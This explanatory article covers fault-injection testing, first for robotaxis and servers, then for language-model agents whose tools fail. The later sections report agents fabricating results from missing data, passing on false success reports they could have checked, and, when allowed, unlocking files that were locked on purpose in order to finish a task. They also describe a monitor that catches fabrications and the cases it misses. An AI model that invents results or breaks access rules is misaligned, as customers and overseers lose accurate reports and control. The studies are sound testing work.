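| Measures | What they calculate from many runs | Coverage, average takeover time |

The activations are easy to neglect. A fault in the code that handles junctions does nothing on a motorway, so a test there would not show its effects.

Fault-injection results can also be ambiguous. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1993), Arlat, Costes and colleagues describe runs in which a fault caused an error but triggered no alarm, and the service continued correctly. Some unobserved mechanism may have removed the error, or it may still be in the system and cause a failure later. The cautious choice is to count such runs as failures. Faults still undetected at the end of the observation period are ambiguous too, since they might have been detected later or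 never. Counting these cases as misses underestimates coverage, which is safer than overestimating it.

### Choosing faults

The taxi's table of degraded modes is a good place to start choosing faults to inject, because each row lists a loss that the designers claim the taxi can handle. Published catalogues can cover losses that the table omits. ETSI's resiliency specification, for example, includes a catalogue of organisational and technical problems for software-based networks.

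*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) lists faults in the motors, sensors, grippers and power supplies of household robots. A joint may lock suddenly or lose strength over time, and a sensor may drop out or drift. The paper's simulator gives each fault one of four severities and makes it temporary or permanent. Gradual faults belong in the taxi's tests too, because switching a sensor off does not show whether the software would notice a sensor slowly going wrong.

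*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) specifies each fault by its type, trigger, duration, severity and expected hazard. Testers need this detail to repeat a test, and an entry such as "lidar fault" is too vague. For the taxi, one entry might specify that the lidar loses 30% of its measurements for two seconds when a pedestrian comes within 40 metres, with late braking as the expected hazard.

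### What each level of testing can show

Engineers can inject faults at several levels, from the wiring of a single computer to a service with customers on it.

| Level | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling cards, cutting power, forcing signals on chip pins | Whether the real detection circuits and switchover work | The effects of most faults inside a chip |
| Corrupting memory or messages | The response to a chosen error, repeated exactly | Faults in hardware that software cannot reach |
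| Simulation | The outcome of thousands of dangerous situations, without harm | Effects that the model leaves out, such as the computer's real timing |
| Real computer connected to a simulated road | The computer's own timing and faults | The behaviour of real sensors, tyres and pedestrians |
| Live trial | The response under real load, including the staff's | The response to anything too dangerous to cause |

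The choice of fault-injection method can change a test's conclusion. In *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003) disturbed the same type of computer in four ways: with heavy ions, by forcing signals on chip pins, with electromagnetic interference, and by flipping bits in its software. An undisturbed computer ran the same task, and a third compared the two outputs.

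The three physical methods mostly triggered the hardware checks. When the experimenters flipped bits in the program's data with all the software checks switched on, the software checks caught more than 95% of the detected errors and the hardware checks caught less than 5%. A team that used only this method might have removed the hardware checks as useless. Flipping bits in the program's code gave results closer to those of the physical methods.

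Heavy ions reached deep inside the chips, but the experimenters could not control where or when the ions struck. Slight voltage changes altered the interference test results so much that they were hard to reproduce. Software injection was the easiest to control and repeat, which largely explains its popularity.

Running each task twice and comparing the results stopped every wrong output except a few caused by heavy ions. Arlat and colleagues suspected that in those cases a chip had stuck long enough to produce the same wrong answer both times. Injecting only bit flips would not have revealed this weakness.

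Messages are easy to corrupt when a robot's programs communicate over a shared messaging system. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) routes a simulated robot's sensor data through an extra program that can distort, delay or drop it, without requiring changes to the program that receives the data.

### Chaos engineering in live services

Netflix developed chaos engineering to find out whether its video service would keep running if servers failed. One of its programs, Chaos Monkey, shut down servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond.

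A trial begins with a steady-state hypothesis, a prediction that some measure of normal service will stay within its usual range despite the fault. Netflix used the number of videos that customers start each second. The taxi fleet could use completed pick-ups per minute, which reflect the service better than how busy the servers are. Comparing the affected taxis with a similar group at the same time works best, because a storm or a football match would change pick-ups in both groups.

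The engineers next decide how much harm the trial may do. Suppose the fleet has ten copies of its dispatch software, each serving 80 taxis, and they want to see what happens when one copy stops answering. They could begin by blocking its answers to only 40 taxis. They should wait until any repairs to other parts of the system are finished and the taxis' own response to losing contact has passed its tests on a closed track.

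The trial also needs a stop condition that a program can apply automatically. One such rule would end the trial at the fifth failed request within a minute. Together, the 40 taxis normally send 3.5 requests a second. If one request in 1,000 usually fails, chance alone would trigger the rule only about once in eight months of continuous testing. If no taxi could reach another copy, and each waited one second before recording a failure, the rule would end the trial within about two and a half seconds.

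The order to stop a trial must not pass through software that the trial has disabled. It is safer to inject a fault that ends by itself after a few minutes unless someone renews it. The stop also needs its own test. *RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026) describes a drone laboratory where an operator's stop once killed the program observing the drone while the trial continued. The stop now aborts the trial, tries to land the drone and blocks a restart for two minutes.

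The main objection to live trials is that they expose customers to failures they would not otherwise have had. For a video service, the harm is slight, and customers benefit if the trial prevents a longer outage. But the objection rules out deliberately freezing a taxi's driving computer on a public road, because that would also endanger pedestrians who never agreed to take part. A robotaxi company should limit live trials to services such as dispatch, and inject faults into the driving system on a test track or in simulation.

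### DriveFI: random and guided injection

Random injection can run for weeks without finding anything dangerous. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents DriveFI, a tool used to inject faults into driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu on simulated roads. A run counted as hazardous if the car came within a metre of an obstacle in its path or left its lane. None of the fault-free baseline runs, 50 for each driving scenario, was hazardous, and neither were any of 5,000 random injections.

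About 2% of the random bit flips in NVIDIA's system changed a driving command. The car recovered every time, partly because new sensor data arrived several times a second and replaced the corrupted values. Another 7% of the flips made the software crash or freeze. Jha and colleagues expected a backup system to handle those cases but did not test one.

They then used a Bayesian network, a model of how the system's variables influence one another, to choose the faults. It works with a safety margin:

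δ = distance to the nearest obstacle − distance needed to stop.

The model predicts how a fault would change the car's speed and direction, and selects the fault if the margin δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. For example, the taxi needs 28 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, so with an obstacle 30 metres away, δ is 2 metres. A fault that raises the taxi's speed to 16 metres per second would be harmless on an empty road, but here it increases the stopping distance to 32 metres and reduces δ to −2 metres.

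The model selected 561 faults in less than four hours, and simulating them took about another 54 hours. In the simulations, 460 of the faults caused hazards, nearly all of them accidents involving a pedestrian. The selected faults clustered in 68 of 7,200 scenes, such as the moment when the car first detected a pedestrian. In one of the three driving scenarios, where every other vehicle was in a different lane, the model found no critical faults.

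This shows that guided injection finds hazards, but the comparison with random injection is less fair than it looks. The three scenarios had 295,200 candidate faults in total. Even if only the 460 were hazardous, 5,000 random picks from the same list should have included about eight of them. The random tests probably found none because many of them injected faults that were not on the list. For instance, 2,400 flipped bits in the graphics processors running NVIDIA's system, whereas all the guided tests used Baidu's.

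The model selected the injected faults for being dangerous, so the 82% hazard rate does not estimate how often a real fault would cause an accident. Engineers should use guided injection to find weaknesses and random sampling to estimate coverage.

### Recent tests of vehicles and robots

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) tested driving software on a real embedded computer connected to a simulated road. They dropped a share of the camera's frames and recorded how often the car completed each manoeuvre.

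| Frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Tight turn | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

If Yuan and Kurdahi had tested only vehicle following, losing one frame in ten would have looked tolerable. The result suggests giving the taxi a degraded mode that forbids overtaking as soon as the camera begins to drop frames. The figures start at 1% frame loss, so they do not show how often the car would have failed with no frames lost. Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped bits in the driving software. Faults in the control program did the most damage and faults in perception the least, presumably because later steps can still correct an early error.

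Their main aim was to have a language model write the tests. They estimate that this cuts the preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to ten minutes. A campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault would still take 203 hours, down from 440, because the runs themselves are no faster. With 10% of frames dropped, the car overtook successfully in 62% of the generated tests and 55% of the hand-made ones. The generated tests identified the same weak manoeuvre, but they do not reliably measure how weak it is.

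Lorite-Mora studied whether robot trials had run under the intended conditions. Of 80 attempts with simulated drones, 60 had an injected fault. Twenty of those 60 passed every check and counted as valid, although programs left over from an earlier run had caused the drone to fly in the wrong simulated world. Including them made the measured tracking error while hovering 28% higher than in the valid trials alone. When the faults that the original checks had missed were repeated 15 times, two new checks blocked every attempt before flight. Lorite-Mora wrote the new checks knowing what the faults were, so the repeats do not show how well the checks would catch unfamiliar ones.

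In a larger simulation with teams of 5, 10 or 20 robots, one robot was faulty in 120 of 180 attempts. The checks rejected all 120 and identified exactly the faulty robot in 115. With a real drone, the checks also rejected all eight attempts with an injected fault. In three of those, the motion-capture cameras also lost track of the drone, an unplanned fault. These experiments show whether researchers can trust a trial, but give little evidence of whether the drones could have kept flying safely.

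Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, ran 150 episodes in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. A language model planned half of them and a fixed script planned the other half, with the same starting positions and faults. Each planner succeeded in 33 of its 60 episodes with a slipping grip, outdated sensor data, unreachable targets, or slipping and outdated data together. The matched runs suggest that these failures came from the physical faults rather than the language model, though there were only five episodes per planner at each fault setting.

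One of Joy's faults was much weaker than intended. The experiment requested sensor delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so every delay was half a second. Anyone who looked only at the requested values would conclude that the arm could cope with data three times as old as it received. Joy also corrupted the planners' output. This stopped the language model every time and never stopped the script, but the comparison is uninformative because the script's plans did not pass through the corrupted step.

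### What ISO 26262 asks for

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, lists fault injection among its test methods for hardware, software and the assembled system. It recommends the method more strongly as the safety integrity level rises from A to D. The level depends on how severe the possible harm is, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it.

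The standard also sets targets for hardware. At level D, at least 99% of faults in safety-related parts, weighted by how often they occur, must be unable to cause a hazard on their own. The target is 97% at level C and 90% at level B. Manufacturers usually calculate these figures from failure-rate tables and an assumed coverage for each safety mechanism. Fault injection can test that assumed coverage, but the standard does not specify how many injections are enough.

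### How many injections are enough?

If a system misses a fraction *p* of faults, the chance that it handles *n* independent injections without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

About 300 runs without a missed fault support a coverage of 99%, because a system that missed 1% of faults would pass all 300 only about one time in 20. If the system misses even one fault, it takes considerably more runs to support the same coverage.

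| Coverage to support | Runs needed with no misses | Runs needed with one miss | Time for the clean runs, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 5 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 10 days |

If the engineers fix the cause of a miss, they have a new version of the system and have to start counting again.

In their 1993 work, Arlat and colleagues did almost 20,000 runs, each about five minutes long, on a network of four computers called Delta-4. They forced false signals onto the pins of chips in one computer's network controller and checked whether the other three carried on. The first version tolerated 85% of the faults that caused an error. Improved software raised this to 90%, and a controller with duplicated, self-checking hardware brought it to 99.55%, with 18 misses in 4,019 runs.

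In 13 of the 18 misses, one healthy computer dropped out along with the faulty one, and in the other five, all three healthy computers did. No run lost exactly two healthy computers, and the upper limit given for that outcome, 0.07%, matches the 3/n rule for an event not seen in n runs. The 95% confidence limits on the overall coverage were 99.34% and 99.70%. Under the study's optimistic assumptions, that narrow range still meant that the network would last anywhere from 800 to 4,000 times as long as a single computer before failing.

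All these calculations assume that the injected faults are representative. Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both the faults and the system's workload at random from those expected in operation. Suppose that 80% of real faults in the taxi's computers are crashes, and 20% are hangs in which the heartbeat continues. If the taxi handles every crash but misses three hangs in ten, its coverage is

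0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70% = 94%.

An engineer who injects 300 crashes will get a clean result and report at least 99%.

The runs must also be independent. Repeating one hang 300 times at the same point on the same simulated bend is closer to one test than to 300. Field records help set the proportions, though they tend to omit faults that clear before anyone investigates. The results do not cover types of fault missing from the list, however many injections are run. The bound also does not measure how often faults occur, which takes operating time to establish.

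### How tests mislead

Many injected faults have no effect. In the 2003 comparison by Arlat and colleagues, up to 42% of the bit flips in the program's data had no visible effect. If 42% of 300 injections do nothing, only 174 test the safety mechanisms, and missing none of them supports a miss rate below 1.7% instead of 1%. The Delta-4 experimenters attached current sensors to their injection devices and found that 93% of the faults had caused an error. Inactive faults also distort other measures. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), a test of software agents, no fault fired in 55 of 450 runs, and excluding those runs raised the measured loss of performance from 60% to 67%.

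Engineers also tend to inject the faults that are easiest to inject. Killing a program takes one command, while making it produce a plausible but wrong plan may take days, so test lists fill up with crashes. *BT-Agent* (2026) includes some of the harder cases. Its simulated robot may receive a false report that it has reached a viewpoint, or press a button without quite activating it. The taxi's engineers should list faults from the failure analysis before considering how to inject them, and keep those they could not inject on the list, marked as untested.

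Testing one fault at a time misses failures that need two. AT&T's switches crashed in 1990 only when a second message arrived while they were still dealing with a neighbouring switch's recovery. Twenty types of fault make 190 pairs, which is too many to test thoroughly in every situation. The most useful pairs to test are two faults with a common cause, such as a dip in the power supply, and a second fault during recovery from the first. A fault's duration also matters. In DriveFI's random tests, setting the throttle command to its maximum for a single randomly chosen frame caused no hazards, but holding it there for 30 frames did when the car had too little time left to brake.

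Finally, a backup may pass its test only because the load was light. Suppose the taxi fleet's two dispatch servers can each answer 50 requests a second. At three in the morning the fleet sends 20 a second, so either server can take over. During the day it sends 70, and the same switchover would overload the remaining server and start a retry storm. The engineers should repeat the test with recorded daytime traffic on a copy of the system, run it long enough for queues to build up, and then bring the first server back while the load is still high. They should also test the taxi's second computer at a crowded junction rather than in an empty depot.

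## Testing language-model agents by making their tools fail

The shop's refund agent depends on its tools much as the taxi depends on its sensors. It reads the payment records, looks up orders and calls the payment service, and any of these tools can respond slowly, return wrong data or not respond at all. Engineers can test how the agent copes by injecting faults, as they do with vehicles and servers, but a bad result is harder to recognise than a taxi leaving its lane. The agent may write a fluent, confident reply that is false, so the testers have to know the right answer in advance.

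### The test point

Testers usually inject faults through a layer of software between the agent and its tools. Iannillo and colleagues built one called MCP-Injector, after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent calls the injector as if it were the tool. The injector reads each call, checks whether a fault applies, forwards or withholds the call, and logs the result. This requires no changes to the agent or the tool.

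| Injected fault | Example with the payment records |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message arrives instead of the records |
| Delay | The records arrive 30 seconds late |
| Dropped reply | Nothing ever arrives |
| Minor mistake | One character of an order number is different |
| Incorrect output | A refund's status has the wrong word in it |
| Invalid output | A number arrives where the agent expects text |

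If a tool changes something, the testers also have to choose whether the fault comes before or after the change. Suppose the refund agent requests a payment and gets a timeout, which looks the same whether the request or the reply was lost. If the request was lost, the agent should try again. If the reply was lost, the payment service has already paid the refund, and trying again without the same reference number pays the customer twice. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested both kinds of loss on a private installation of GitLab, a service for storing code and tracking tasks.

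Testers also set how long each fault lasts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a test system called RetryRealistic, in which each retry of a locked database has a 50% chance of success. An agent that retries up to three times therefore succeeds 87.5% of the time. A file with its permissions removed stays inaccessible however often the agent tries, so the agent has to find the information elsewhere or report that it can't get it.

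AgentChaos, a tool that Tan and colleagues published in 2026, alters the language model's responses, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). This can test how the agent's software handles a damaged reply from the model, which a fault-injection layer on the tool side cannot. The log should mark each injected fault, wherever it enters. The method in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) labels the affected step in the record of the run, so that testers can separate the injected fault from its consequences.

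### A fault mix taken from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues wanted to inject faults in realistic proportions, so they collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public collections of MCP tool code and had a language model classify the failures reported there. In the resulting mix, 71% of the faults are explicit errors, 19% are wrong content without an error message, and 10% are delays or dropped replies.

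The mix is deliberately heavy in permanent faults, which make up 91.3% of it. Bug reports, like other field records, tend to omit faults that clear by themselves, so short faults are probably much more common in practice than in the mix. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress test. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that fired in their experiment were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on how agents handle brief interruptions.

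The experiment tested two models in three frameworks (the software that passes messages between a model and its tools) on 25 tasks. Each combination ran three times with faults, three times with the injector idle and three times with no injector, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model graded the work. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the idle injector to 3.23 with faults.

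Between 88% and 97% of the faulted runs still ended normally, depending on the model and framework, so an operator who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. Some of the high scores were also misleading. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory without using the conversion tool, and the grader gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Recalling conversion factors is harmless, but a refund agent that answered from memory would be inventing a customer's payment history.

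The choice of framework appeared to matter, though the evidence is weak. Agents built with LangChain lost less of their score than agents built with the other two frameworks, but one of these differences was barely statistically significant. LangChain agents encountered about two faults per run, compared with almost nine for agents in the framework with the most tool calls, so some of their advantage may come from calling fewer tools.

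### Refused access and missing data

An average score doesn't show whether a poor answer was an honest report of failure or an invention. Kaynar and colleagues separate the two. They gave agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had a known answer and an alternative route to it. They then injected nine types of fault and sorted the final answers into three groups:

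- correct, including answers reached by a workaround;
- honest failure, in which the agent reports that it could not get the data, or gives no result;
- fabrication, in which the agent states a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

Four agents did 2,100 runs with faults.

| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
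| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. A buyer who compared only their recovery rates would miss this difference.

The type of fault made an even larger difference. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access to a file. Of the runs with refused access, 78.1% ended in honest failure.

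| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing, no error | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Access refused | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of missing data, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the data had nothing to cut and arrived unchanged.

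A second experiment made the comparison fairer by changing only the content of the tool's reply, at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated information in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained partial data, 19.8% when it was empty but valid, and 16.0% when it was a refusal. For the refund agent, an empty list could be worse than the 19.8% suggests, because it looks like proof that nobody has refunded the order.

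Kaynar and colleagues found evidence against another explanation they had considered, that agents invent answers after many failed retries. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once and went on as if the data were good. With permanent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in only 7% of runs. This doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication, since an agent retries when it has already noticed a problem.

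*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) directly measured how often agents notice tool failures. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. Detecting false alarms requires trials in which nothing is wrong. Agents reported problems in 26.8% of those trials too, so part of the 58.8% was probably indiscriminate suspicion.

The easiest fix may be to change the tool. If the payment records tool can't return a complete list, it should return an error, because agents handle errors far better than missing entries. Where that isn't possible, the reply should include the total number of entries, so that ordinary code can compare it with the number received.

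### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch fabrications. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches the agent after an error appears and can send it corrections. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor runs these checks:

1. For a total, count or average, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch.
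2. Code takes the main values stated in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
3. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. The language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

When the monitor rejects an answer, it tells the agent to revise and lets it resubmit once, so a mistaken rejection need not ruin a correct answer. The monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, correct recovery was 54.7% and fabrication was 13.4%.

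Most of the final checks use code because an early version, which asked the language model whether the answer was fabricated, worked poorly. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model had no better access to the truth than the agent did, whereas code can check whether a number appears in a reply.

The monitor handles missing data poorly. Fabrication in these cases fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the fourth check it did not fall at all. The monitor starts supervising only after a visible error, and missing data produce none. The final checks don't help much either. If an agent receives half the rows and adds them up to $32,000, recalculating gives the same total. These checks test only whether an answer agrees with the data received, so detecting incomplete data requires a separate check.

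Before the agent pays a refund, code in the refund system should check that the number of earlier refunds listed matches the count in the records. If the count is missing or doesn't match, the agent should pay nothing.

Giving an agent more freedom to repair its tools adds risk. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek's correct answers in the refused-access tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This counts as recovery in the test, but in a business somebody may have locked the file on purpose, and an agent that unlocks it has broken a rule to finish a task. Testers should decide beforehand which file permissions the agent may change.

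### Warnings, hints and advice

Kaynar and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' instructions telling them to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from about 15% to 6% when access was refused. The instruction didn't help when data was missing, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that hasn't noticed a gap doesn't know that the instruction applies.

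A fuller warning helped more in another study. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a test of 400 tasks, each run without a fault and with four kinds of fault. A faulty tool returns either an explicit error or a well-formed but wrong answer, and the fault either affects one call or is permanent. The warning stated that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. When tools returned wrong answers that a retry would correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 6.75% of tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it. It succeeded in 71.25% of tasks when there was no fault.

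The two results are compatible. ToolMaze's wrong answers include some that a suspicious reader could catch, such as a negative number of items in stock, while half a sales table looks complete. The ToolMaze prompt also told agents both what to avoid and how to recover. However, Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with faults, so they did not measure how often warned agents reject good data.

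In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured separately how much agents gain from information about a fault and from extra attempts. Their benchmark has 1,106 tasks, and they checked that each one remained solvable after the fault, because an impossible task would make every agent look fragile. On a sample of 200 tasks, they gave agents that had failed either ten more rounds or a short explanation of the problem with the tools. Across five models, the extra rounds raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the explanation raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points.

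Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. That fits the other results, but an operator would gain less than the experiment suggests. The testers gave both kinds of help only after a failure, which they could identify because they had the right answer. In normal operation, nobody would know that the agent needed help.

Advice can also do harm. In Sachin Gupta's main experiment, when agents tried to finish too early, software kept them from finishing and sent them either a list of unfinished steps with advice or a neutral message offering one more turn. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 124 of 216 runs with the advice and 142 with the neutral message. In all 20 cases where only the neutral message worked, the agent had hit a rate limit, a temporary refusal because of too many requests, and the advised agent then gave up without calling another tool. The advice ended with an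 instruction to report incomplete work if any step remained blocked, and the agent may have treated a wait of a few seconds as a block.

Two other models showed no clear effect. A later version of the advice also gave agents facts from the execution log. It did better, producing the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. Engineers who add a warning to the refund agent's instructions should therefore compare it with a neutral message given at a similar time, and include runs in which every tool works.

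### Whether the agent had seen contrary evidence

An agent can give a customer the same false message because of different faults. Suppose the payment service reports that it has paid a refund when it hasn't, and the agent passes this on to the customer. The agent may have ignored a record it had already read that showed no payment, or it may have failed to check.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, worked out how to separate these cases. They ran 1,191 tests with faults in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. For every fault, they first established that the agent could have found evidence against it through its normal tools before using the false information. They then recorded when this evidence reached the agent. To support the claim that the agent relied on a false report despite the evidence, a run has to satisfy

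T(evidence) < T(first use),

where each *T* is the step at which the event happens.

In one type of test, the airline's system accepted a change to a reservation and reported success, but left the reservation as it was. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent treated this false report as true in a message or an action. Only 17 of these runs show an agent ignoring evidence that the report was false, because only in those had the evidence reached the agent before it first used the report. In another 27 the evidence came later, and in the other 57 the agent never saw it.

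The 57 agents that never checked the reservation still made an error, since they could have read it before telling the customer about it. A system can help such agents by requiring them to read a record back after every change, but this doesn't help an agent that reads the record and disregards it.

In 115 matched pairs, removing a cue to read the reservation again cut the number of agents that reread it from 61 to 18 and raised the number that adopted the false report from 76 to all 115. One line in a tool's reply can therefore change the result of a fault test, so testers should leave such lines exactly as they are in the real system.

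Testers should record at least these events for each run:

- the step at which the false information reached the agent;
- the step at which the agent first used it, in a message or a tool call;
- the step at which contrary evidence reached the agent, if it did;
- whether the agent's last message still relied on the false information;
- whether the agent undid any change it had made because of it.

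The last two can differ. An agent may apologise for a wrong refund without recovering the money.

Automated graders are not yet good enough to fill in this record alone. One language-model judge, given a full description of each fault, found the exact step of the first mistaken use in only 49% of cases. It also marked the agent as fooled in 16 of the 20 runs it assessed in which the agent had not been. Broad outcomes are easier to grade. Two models that Kaynar and colleagues used to sort runs agreed on the detailed type of behaviour in 67% of runs and on the broad outcome (correct, honest failure or fabrication) in 94%. *ToolFailBench* (2026) uses categories of intermediate detail, separating agents that skip a tool, ignore its result or invent its output.

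### Repeated runs, reworded requests and long tasks

A language model can respond differently to the same request, which makes it harder to compare runs with and without a fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two runs of the same task without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Given that variation, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The effects of timeouts and corrupted data were too small to distinguish from chance. Testers who run each task once with a fault and once without may be measuring mostly noise.

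Aayush Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines repetition with two other sources of variation, the wording of the request and the frequency of faults. The result is a surface

R(k, ε, λ),

the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts when the rewording has strength ε and the faults have intensity λ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Rewording alone cut success from 96.9% to 88.1%, so a fault test that always uses the same polished request will flatter the agent.

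The same study compared a simple agent with one that reflects on its mistakes before trying again. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52. Chance could explain that difference, and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old. The result is still a reason to test whether reflection helps before adding it.

Agents meet more faults on longer tasks. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents fill gaps in a timetable. The number of gaps set the task's length, and the number of misleading options separately set its difficulty. They then refused 10% or 30% of tool calls at random. Performance fell at every length and difficulty, and fell most on long, hard tasks. The model they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, took 156 steps on average without refusals. If each step is one call, it would meet about 16 refusals per task at the 10% rate.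 An agent that handles a single refusal well 95% of the time would get through 16 without a mistake only 44% of the time.

### Do stronger models tolerate faults better?

The answer depends partly on the meaning of "tolerate". Suppose one model succeeds in 40% of tasks normally and 20% with faults, and another in 80% normally and 40% with faults. The second completes twice as many faulted tasks, but both keep the same share of their normal performance:

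share kept = success with faults / success without faults.

Some studies report the success rate with faults and others the share kept, so they can appear to disagree when they don't.

| Study | Models tested | Result for stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss 20B and 120B | The larger one kept no larger share |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Recovery improved with size, but slowly |
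| Tian and colleagues | Twelve, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No clear advantage for large commercial models |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | More correct answers, but not always fewer fabrications |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, two DeepSeek models | Very different checking habits |
| Sachin Gupta | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude | The newest completed every recoverable case observed |

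The result from Iannillo and colleagues is the easiest to read too much into. Their two models come from one family and differ sixfold in size but scored almost the same without faults, so the comparison tests the effect of size much more than that of ability. The larger model finished 91.1% of its faulted runs and the smaller one 95.6%. That difference could be chance, and they say they cannot exclude a modest effect in either direction.

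Zhu and colleagues compared six open models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in size, normal success rose by 17.85 percentage points but recovery from faults rose by only 4.88, so the gap between normal and faulted performance widened. Among the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest normal success rate, 77%, and kept 28% of it when faults were introduced. GPT-5.5 had a normal success rate of 70% and kept 45% of it. Adding a warning to the prompt raised Claude's share to 55%, a larger gain than switching from Claude to GPT-5.5.

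The newest results, from later experiments by Sachin Gupta, are better. GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case observed, while GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 72 of 96 planned runs. But the tasks were narrow. The prompt supplied the text the agents had to enter, and the surrounding software waited out rate limits and blocked duplicate changes. Most of the faults were visible errors or lost replies. In an earlier experiment, during bursts of server errors, advice made GPT-6.1 Sol fail 17 times when the neutral message would have let it succeed. Advice never made it succeed when the neutral message would have let it fail.

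Silent faults remain harder to handle, even for fairly recent models. When the airline's system falsely reported success, GPT-5.6 Terra passed on the false report in every run that He and colleagues could assess. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation first in all 29 runs and repeated the false report once. The two models are from the same generation, so a model's general strength is a poor guide to whether it will check a tool's report.

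The studies suggest that current models recover well from visible errors, at least on short tasks with good surrounding software. They don't justify expecting the same when data are missing or a tool falsely reports success. None of the studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026 on missing data, the fault most likely to produce a fabrication.

### A test plan for the refund agent

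The shop's engineers need a test copy of the order system, the payment records and the payment service, so that no real money moves. They fill it with invented orders, including some marked as already refunded, and record the correct payment for each as the ground truth. They also need a fault injector between the agent and its tools, and a log of every call, kept where the agent cannot alter it.

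| Fault | Duration | Acceptable result | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records refuse access | Whole run | Pays nothing and explains why | Pays without checking |
| Records omit half the entries, no error | Whole run | Detects the wrong count and pays nothing | Pays a second refund |
| Records return an empty list | One call | Reads the list again, then decides | Treats the order as never refunded |
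| Payment request never arrives | One call | Retries with the same reference number | Reports a payment that did not happen |
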